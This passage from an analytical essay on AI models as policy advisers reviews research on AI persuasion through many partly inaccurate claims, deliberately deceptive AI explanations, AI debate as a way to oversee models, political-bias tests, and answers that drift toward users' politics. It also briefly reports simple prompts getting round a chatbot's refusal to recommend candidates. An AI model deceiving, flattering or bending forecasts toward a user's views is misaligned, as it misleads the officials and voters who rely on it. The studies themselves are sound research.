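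Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A single conversation may therefore have little effect on what a voter thinks next year, but a council might vote the week after its members read the advice, and officials who consult a chatbot every day have many conversations.

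The models in these studies were instructed to persuade, and an official's chatbot normally has no such instruction. But the official can't easily rule one out, because whoever builds a government tool on a commercial model also writes its system message.

### Why the number of claims matters more than their truth

The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 study, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 study, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

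A model with web search rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 study as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction cut the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

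Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effects of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. It would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A reader would therefore see six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and more than three times as many accurate ones.

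The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appeared because a model told to give many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

People were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were wrong. In the 2026 study, the share of wrong claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from the wrong claims as from the right ones.

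An official who asks a model for "all the evidence" on congestion charges is giving an instruction like the one that lowered accuracy, although she isn't also asking the model to persuade her. Her request sounds like good practice, but it also gives her more to check. At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes about three hours, compared with one hour for 12.

A false claim becomes more believable when a reason comes with it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict on the headline, and participants could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and others also saw a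 reason for it.

The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected.

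Danry and colleagues also report that explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than explanations for right ones. This difference may partly reflect what people already believed. If they start out mostly right, a right verdict gives them little to change, while a wrong verdict can change their beliefs much more. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons doesn't have this problem, so its result is more convincing.

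GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers filtered out the weaker ones. GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models can write better arguments for false claims if someone tells them to.

Readers believed false headlines less when the headlines didn't follow from the reasons given for them. An official can check whether a conclusion follows from its reason without looking anything up. For example, "Stockholm has a congestion charge, so ours will cut traffic by 10%" fails this check because, even if Stockholm has a charge, that doesn't show that another city's charge would cut traffic by 10%.

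### Persuasion by good evidence

People ought to change their minds when the evidence is good. If a councillor wrongly believes that no city has ever reduced its traffic with a charge, a model would help her by showing her figures from cities that did. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Their own third experiment also contains some evidence in favour of conversation. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of discussing the question. Among people who got no feedback and disagreed at first, 25% accepted the hinted answer when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. For conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Discussion made people somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers but much more likely to accept right ones, so here it did help them tell the two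 apart.

This analysis was exploratory, and the benefit depended on how confident people were at the start. Across all four experiments, the models were about 17 percentage points more successful with true answers than with false ones when people began 90% confident, but only about one point more successful when they began 50% confident. An official usually consults a model on questions she is unsure about, so she would get little of this protection. Confident people were also often wrong, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

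A model can be honest without losing much influence, since invented facts added nothing to persuasion. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, depending on what it replaces. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, and a council that ignores a chatbot's advice may rely on a lobby group's leaflet instead.

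I find this comparison fair, but if readers can't tell from a conversation whether a model is accurate, the quality of what they learn depends on the people who train the model and write its instructions.

### Two models arguing in front of a reader

A reader who can't check a model's claims might have a second model dispute them. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than continuing to defend it.

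Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each session went as follows:

1. The reader judges the claim true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
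2. One copy of GPT-4o argues that the claim is true and another that it is false, both citing sources that the researchers supplied.
3. The reader questions either side or points out a problem.
4. The two sides and the reader go through two more rounds.
5. The reader gives a final verdict, a new confidence and written reasons.

In the comparison sessions, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for one side over three rounds and answered the reader's questions. The researchers chose its side at random, so it argued for the correct side about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

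| Readers | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

After a debate, mainstream readers were 15.2 points more accurate than after a single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but they responded differently to the single adviser. When it argued against an answer they had got right, mainstream readers kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were more used to doubting authority.

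Among mainstream readers, about 43% of those who began with the wrong answer corrected it after the debate, while about 13% of those who began with the right answer no longer held it. This suggests that debate did more than push everyone towards the middle.

Readers' confidence was also more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single adviser, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the single-adviser score and only slightly worse than the debate score.

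However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a very bad one. The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison. Readers ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right, and about 37% of the time when it was wrong. If r is the share of the time that it is right, a single adviser beats debate's 70% when:

84 × r + 37 × (1 − r) > 70

This gives r above about 70%. The estimate is rough, since only 68 people took part and readers might treat a better adviser differently. It suggests that debate protects readers from an adviser that is often wrong, but that readers with a good adviser would do better just to listen to it. The best argument for using debate is that, for most policy advice, nobody knows which kind of adviser the model is.

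### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten less familiar scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate, so the results do not rest on repeated judgments by the same few people.

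Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started with more errors to correct. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right at the end. Guessing between the two options would get 46 right on average, and 53 is only about 1.5 standard errors above that. So the debates corrected many false beliefs, but people's final judgments were still not reliable.

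When several people judged a debate and their votes were weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A council committee is already such a group, but its members would need to form their own views before hearing each other's.

A government might prefer to have another model judge the debate, because models are cheap and, unlike people, don't get bored. The results are mixed, and the paper's title is a little too negative. When the researchers did not first try to give the judging models false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could just about be due to chance. Both models were already right far more often than the people were, so a debater arguing for the wrong side had more right answers to overturn. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the groups' accuracy.

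### Where debate fails

Debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that debate without such an advantage did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A model has been trained on far more studies of the effects of congestion charges than a councillor has read, but the councillor may know more about her own city's roads.

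Both sides may also leave out the same fact, because the debaters in both experiments were copies of one model and have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a large hospital is about to open just inside the charging zone and none of the documents mention it. Neither debater will bring it up, however hard they attack each other. The reader may then be worse off than with a single adviser, because hearing both sides makes her think she has heard everything. Using models from two different companies would help only if one of them had the missing information.

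The side that argues better may be wrong. Carro and colleagues had some judges discuss a debate in panels. On panels of similar judges, outnumbered members with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered members with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels with more varied members. A true claim about traffic can also be harder to argue than a false one, because "it depends on the buses" takes longer to explain than "London did it and it worked".

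The reader also cannot rely on how sure the debaters sound, because both sides may expect to win, as often happened in Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

Giving both sides of a debate equal time can suggest that the evidence is evenly split. Suppose similar charges have worked in nine cities out of ten, so a well-informed councillor would give this one a 90% chance of working. She reads a debate in which each side gets three turns, and the opponent spends all three on the tenth city. If she now puts the chance at 60%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.18. A test that records only which side she favours would miss this, because at 60% she still picks the right one. The models could reduce the problem by first agreeing on how many studies support each position, but instructing them to win does little to encourage this.

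Someone also has to choose the two sides of a debate. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations argued for and against one exam answer, and every claim in the COVID-19 study was either true or false. But a council that sets up a debate between a £5 charge and no charge will hear no argument for a parking levy, which may be better than either.

On whether the charge is fair, two honest debaters could argue for opposite conclusions without either having a falsehood for the other to expose.

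## Policy questions that turn on values

A cautious developer might conclude that its model should forecast the traffic, state a probability and leave questions about fairness to the councillors, because voters chose them, not the model, to make that judgement. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can keep values out of advice in this way.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

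Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should be much surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement, even if the scientist doesn't notice making it.

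A model that writes "the charge will cut traffic" has accepted a hypothesis in this sense. If the chance is really 70%, the model has treated 70% as enough for an unqualified statement, without information about how serious a mistake would be for this council.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child and a veterinarian wants to give it to a monkey. The evidence is the same for both, but the physician should demand a higher probability. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't suit both, and applying the stricter standard to both would make the veterinarian throw away vaccine he could have used. So the scientist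 should tell both the probability and let each decide.

This is a good argument for having models state probabilities instead of flat conclusions.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious against his own view, and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

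The objection applies in practice to language models. Before a department shows a model's probabilities to officials, someone has to decide how many past forecasts to check and how large a calibration error to tolerate. A department can reasonably tolerate a larger error when it uses the forecasts to plan leaflets than when it uses them to plan roads.

### Choices that a probability doesn't remove

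Values also enter before anyone calculates a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces the debate back to Rudner's time, extends his point to the earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks overregulating the chemical, while not counting it risks letting people come to harm. The final probability depends on many such decisions, but a reader can't identify them from the number.

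In Douglas's view, values may influence how much evidence an adviser requires, but they must not take the place of evidence. A model may require stronger evidence before stating that a charge won't hurt low-income drivers, because an error would hurt people with little money to spare. But the charge's climate benefits must not lead the model to lower its estimate of the harm.

Katie Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), partly by generalising his assumption about how scientists must report their results. The form of a report can matter when it uses a scale like the IPCC's, where "likely" means a chance above 66%. If repeated runs of a model give estimates between 64% and 68%, the model still has to use the word or leave it out, and the better choice depends on whether it would be worse to encourage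 a bad scheme or discourage a good one.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can make it conditional: "If drivers here respond as they did in London, traffic will fall." An adviser can safely assert such a sentence whatever the stakes.

Betz's reply works fairly well for the wording of a single claim, but it doesn't determine which claims to make. A model could forecast the effect of the charge on traffic, air quality, shop takings or the monthly budget of a cleaner who drives to a night shift. Even if all four forecasts were perfectly calibrated, a briefing that contained only the first three would favour the charge. The choice of studies has the same effect, and so does the choice to call the fee a "charge" or a "tax".

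Models differ in what they choose to look up. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, OpenAI's model searched more often for the candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. The question mentioned none of these issues, so the models made a political choice before they compared any candidates.

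### The congestion charge with weights

If an adviser can't avoid value judgements, it can at least state them so that councillors can change them. Rudner thought that being objective partly meant being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains.

Suppose the charge brings the city a benefit of 10 units if traffic falls by at least 10%, and nothing otherwise. Low-income drivers bear a burden of 6 units in either case. Let w be the weight that a councillor gives to their burden. At w = 1, a unit of burden on these drivers counts exactly as much as a unit of benefit to the city, and a councillor who thinks that losses matter more to people with little money will use a higher weight. If p is the chance that traffic falls, the charge is worth adopting when:

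10p > 6w

The example briefing gave a 70% chance overall and 50% if the bus operator can't add rush-hour services. At 70%, the left side of the formula is 7, so a councillor would favour the charge if her weight, w, is below 1.17. At 50%, the threshold falls to 0.83. In general, she would favour the charge if the chance is more than 0.6 times her weight.

| Weight on low-income drivers | Chance needed | At 70% | At 50% (no extra buses) |
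|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 30% | For | For |
| 0.8 | above 48% | For | For |
| 1.0 | above 60% | For | Against |
| 1.5 | above 90% | Against | Against |

Only the councillor with a weight of 1.0 needs to ring the bus operator, because only her vote depends on the answer. The first and last councillors disagree about values so much that no forecast between 30% and 90% would make them vote the same way, and commissioning a better traffic study for them would waste money. But councillors with weights of 0.9 and 1.1 need chances of 54% and 66% to vote for the charge, so at 70% they both vote for it without having to settle their disagreement about fairness.

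A model could turn this into conditional advice:

> There is a 70% chance that the charge will work. That is high enough to justify the charge if you give the burden on low-income drivers no more than 1.17 times the weight of an equal benefit to the city. If the operator cannot add buses, that limit falls to 0.83, so anyone who weighs the two equally should find out whether it can before voting. Anyone who gives the burden 1.5 times the weight would need the chance of success to be above 90% to support the charge, and should look for ways to reduce the burden instead.

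The last suggestion may be the most useful. A discount that halves the burden to 3 units lowers the chance of success needed at w = 1.5 from 90% to 45%. More people would then keep driving, so the chance of success might drop from 70% to, say, 60%, which is still above 45%.

The arithmetic also involves value judgements. Choosing the 10 and the 6 meant comparing minutes saved in traffic with pounds taken from a household budget. The calculation also gives no value to a fall of 9%, which makes little sense. Few councillors could say what weight they use, but most could say whether they would accept the charge at these odds, and that answer puts a limit on the weight. A councillor who thinks it wrong in principle to charge rich and poor the same fee will reject the whole exercise, because no weight expresses her view. The advice should state that view in words rather than invent a number for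 it.

Voters seem to want this kind of help. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote. Ballot measures are often contested policy questions listed without a party label.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

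The 70% estimate may itself be too precise. The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that gives an exact prediction without showing how much it depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. If the model assumes that local drivers will behave like Londoners, it might get 70%. If it assumes only that they will behave like drivers in some city that has tried a charge, the evidence might support anything from 40% to 85%.

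Even that wide range is enough for some councillors to decide. The one who needs 30% can vote for the charge and the one who needs 90% can vote against it, because both thresholds lie outside the range. The one who needs 60% learns that the evidence doesn't settle her vote, whereas a single figure of 70% would have suggested that it did.

Sometimes experts disagree about how traffic works, and not just about the numbers to put into an agreed model. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty. In one traffic model, drivers might switch to buses, and the charge might have a 90% chance of working. In another, drivers might take detours through side streets, and the chance might be 50%. An AI adviser that averages the two will report 70%, the same figure it would report if every expert had agreed on 70%.

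That average may be good enough for a single vote on expected value, but it doesn't show how much the council would gain by finding out which traffic model is right. At w = 1, the charge is a good idea under the first model and a bad one under the second. The average also doesn't show the risk that many councils share. If fifty councils each had an independent 70% chance of success, about 35 of their charges would work. If the two traffic models disagree in the same way everywhere, the number will be about 45 or about 25, depending on which is right.

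Jeffrey reports that some statisticians think nobody can justify any probability in many cases. He discusses a rule for such cases, minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome with the charge is a burden of 6w and no benefit, while without the charge nothing changes, so minimax rejects the charge however small the burden is. Jeffrey considers the rule too cautious for general use because it treats nature as an opponent trying to hurt us. A milder rule, minimax regret, compares how much the council could later wish it had chosen differently. Its regret is 6w if it adopts a charge that fails and 10 − 6w if it rejects one that would have worked. Adopting has the smaller regret when w is below 0.83, the same cutoff as if the charge had a 50% chance of working.

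The rules for deciding without probabilities give different answers, and choosing between them means judging how cautious to be with other people's money. A trial may be better than any of the rules. Stockholm ran its congestion charge for about seven months in 2006, then switched it off and held a referendum before making it permanent.

### False balance and false certainty

A model can present a settled fact as disputed. For example, it might write "Supporters say that congestion charges have reduced traffic in some cities, while critics disagree," even though traffic counts show the reductions. It can also, even in the same briefing, treat an open value question as settled by stating that "a charge is a fair way to pay for roads."

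Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company wants Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Consensus seems the right test, since people dispute some facts and agree on some moral questions, such as whether slavery was wrong. When a disagreement falls between consensus and an even split, a model can say how lopsided it is. This avoids the false impression of equal support that giving each side equal time can create.

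Someone still has to decide when a claim is settled, which is Rudner's problem again. Deciding too early stops people from finding an error, and deciding too late gives bad arguments more attention than they deserve. The harm from each mistake varies by claim.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for even-handedness

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests for one essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another defending the Republicans'. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three good paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

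Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are not fully comparable, because Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions from its app, which ask for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no such instructions. Anthropic reports that these instructions can appreciably affect the score.

The newest Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) scored 99% for even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run site found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for this result. Its own small test gave a similar result, with outside models judging Haiku and Sonnet even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A score of 99% leaves almost no room for the test to show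 improvement.

A model can get a high score by helping both sides equally well, even if it doesn't show each reader both sides. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so more often than any other model, but in only 46% of its replies. An official who asks for the case for a congestion charge may therefore get an excellent essay that leaves out the case against it.

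The test may also reward false balance. Some prompts ask what research supports a position, and the grader looks for similar strength of evidence on both sides. Where the research favours one side, an honest model's two replies should differ in strength.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed about even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. The models may be better judges, or they may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

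OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test of about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions raised the models' bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. The test leaves out web search, so it would not detect the kind of difference Parikh found in what models look up.

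OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most replies have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or public policy. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, fewer than about one in 575 political replies would show signs of bias, which is still low.

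### What independent tests find

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a study that compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 issues with the positions of the parties in Sweden's parliament. Five models were usually near the middle, but Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

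In Parikh's study, researchers told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. That is a fair defence for voters, although Parikh says simple prompts got round the refusals. It is less reassuring for governments, because contractors build official tools on the developer interface.

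In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to rate models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in many of them. An accurate answer can look slanted to someone who is wrong about the facts, so perceived slant doesn't prove bias. But it is stronger evidence of bias when people on the favoured side see it too.

Grok's results show how much a model's measured political lean depends on the test method. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, but later tests found Grok well away from the centre. The tests used different versions of Grok, which may explain part of the gap. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party whenever someone makes it choose.

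### Whether a model can be neutral at all

US federal agencies must now buy models that serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system, because a model amplifies the most common views in its training data. She also criticises the rule for letting vendors assess themselves.

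Her point about data is only part of the case against full neutrality. Any answer also has to mention something first, choose a word for the fee and stop somewhere. Taking the political middle doesn't solve this, because the middle is also a position, and it shifts. A text on healthcare from the middle of Swedish politics would strike many Americans as left-wing. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that the more kinds of symmetry a test requires, the fewer models will pass.

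The tests are still useful, even though no model can be perfectly neutral. Anthropic's scores ranged from 66% to 97%, so the models clearly differed in something that their developers could change. A department can test for narrow kinds of neutrality that matter to its work, such as whether the model is as willing to criticise a charge as to defend one. When it reports the results, it should name the kinds of neutrality it tested and not call the model "neutral".

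### Answers that follow the user's politics

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested one narrow kind of neutrality: whether ChatGPT gives people of different parties the same answer. Just before the midterms, 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same political questions from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of their past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much answers varied by chance. Two AI judges rated the answers' slant on a seven-point scale without knowing which answers had used memory.

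With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the scale. They were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The effect was clearer for Democrats than for Republicans. The tone and the political leaning of the sources hardly changed, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

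One measure, which didn't require an AI judge, was how often answers named the Republican candidate first. For Democratic users, memory cut that share from 56% to 48%. This counts as a shift towards the user's party, but it also brought the answers closer to an even split.

CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated the test with 167 people about a week after the vote. The lean towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, with weaker statistical evidence than in the first test (p = 0.07). Both analyses are preliminary. ChatGPT had also become more likely to name a candidate who matched the user's stated priority, doing so in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576, so an audit of a chatbot can apparently go out of date within two weeks.

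The effect on any one answer is tiny, and the questions were about elections, not road charges. AlgorithmWatch's test with two German politicians' offices produced a much larger reversal, but in that test the senders had described their own concerns. Council members from different parties could each consult their own account, get answers with slightly different emphases and mistake them for independent advice. They could avoid this by asking once, with memory off, and sharing the answer.

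Advice can reasonably depend on who is asking. If a councillor tells the model that she counts the burden on low-income drivers 1.5 times as heavily as other costs, it should advise her against the charge at a probability of 70%, and it should advise her colleague with a weight of 0.5 to support it. In the formula 10p > 6w, the weight w reflects the councillor's values, and she should state it herself so that the model doesn't guess it from her party. The probability p is a forecast about traffic and should be the same for every user. A department can check this by sending the same question several times from each of several accounts with different political histories. If opponents of road charges keep getting 55% and supporters keep getting 75%, the users' politics are affecting the forecast.

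## What the law requires public bodies to explain

A public body may face several demands for explanation, which the law treats separately, and an answer to one may be useless for another. If a council adopts a congestion charge, a shopkeeper may ask why it chose a charge over a parking levy, and a driver may ask why she didn't get the low-income discount. If the council used an AI model for any of this, an auditor may ask for evidence that the model works.

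| Demand | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a policy | Why a charge and not a parking levy? | The reasons the council relied on, with the evidence for them |
| Reasons for a decision about one person | Why did this driver not get the discount? | What produced the result in her case |
| Documents for a buyer or auditor | Is this model good enough to use? | Test results over many cases |

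### Justifications and causal accounts

A justification gives reasons that support a decision. A causal account says what produced it, so it corresponds to a faithful explanation.

Suppose the council's software refuses the driver's discount because it has recorded her income as £52,000 instead of £25,000. She also lives just outside the area where the discount applies, so the refusal is right anyway. If the council tells her only that she lives outside the area, it has given her a good justification, but she won't learn that her income record is wrong, and the software will refuse her again if she moves into the area.

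An auditor cannot learn from either kind of explanation how often the software makes such mistakes. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) similarly distinguish between experts, who establish a model's reliability from its track record across everyone it is used on, and a person contesting a decision, who needs information about her own case that a layperson can use.

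### Reasons for a policy

In the United States, a court can set aside a federal agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency didn't explain it properly. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Transportation Department's road safety agency cancelled the requirement because carmakers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts, and drivers could detach most of these and leave them unused. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, partly because it hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags alone.

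Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. A rule can fail because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the rule, so better reasons written after someone sues, whether by the agency's lawyers or by an AI model, can't save the rule.

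In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's stated reason for a decision because it didn't appear to be the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found that the evidence could support a decision to add the question, but the stated reason was contrived. The administration later dropped the question.

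So a reason can be plausible and supported by evidence and still fail in court because it is unfaithful. Such cases are rare because judges don't normally look beyond the reasons in the official record without strong signs of bad faith. The Court also said that officials may arrive with a policy in mind and ask their lawyers to find a legal basis for it. The problem in the census case was that the Secretary's stated reason didn't match the records.

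A model makes it much easier to produce a contrived reason. An official who wants to cancel a rule can ask for five legal justifications and pick the one most likely to survive in court. If a judge saw her prompts, the prompts might show the mismatch between her stated and real reasons as clearly as the internal records did in the census case.

A newer problem arises when an official has no hidden motive because she has hardly thought about the matter. The model recommends a rule and writes the reasons, and she signs. *State Farm* and the census case both dealt with reasoning by people, and neither settles what a court should do when nobody at the agency considered the reasons it published. A challenger would probably find it easier to show that the published reasons omit an obvious alternative than to prove that nobody had considered them.

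### Drafting rules with Gemini

The problem may soon reach the courts. In January 2026, the news site ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department, whose safety agency lost the *State Farm* case, planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it.

At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He told colleagues that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

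One person at the demonstration remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of these documents "word salad". That is an alarming view for a rule-making department, because the preamble is where an agency explains its reasons and the part a court reads to decide whether the rule is arbitrary.

The presenter expected staff to catch the model's errors by proofreading. Proofreading can catch a false statistic, but the agency in *State Farm* lost partly because it had not considered requiring airbags. A proofreader who doesn't already know the subject is unlikely to notice an omission like that in a fluent 40-page document. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

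Some academics told ProPublica that a model could be useful as a research assistant with plenty of supervision, which seems right. It could help an agency meet the *State Farm* standard by listing alternatives the staff had missed or checking whether the draft answers each public objection. The legal risk comes from using a model to skip the reasoning that the preamble is supposed to record.

The standard also applies to cancelling rules, as it did in *State Farm*. A leaked presentation from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations and draft the documents, but each cancellation would need its own reasons.

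### A right to know what was actually done

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), academics argued for six years over whether this created a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

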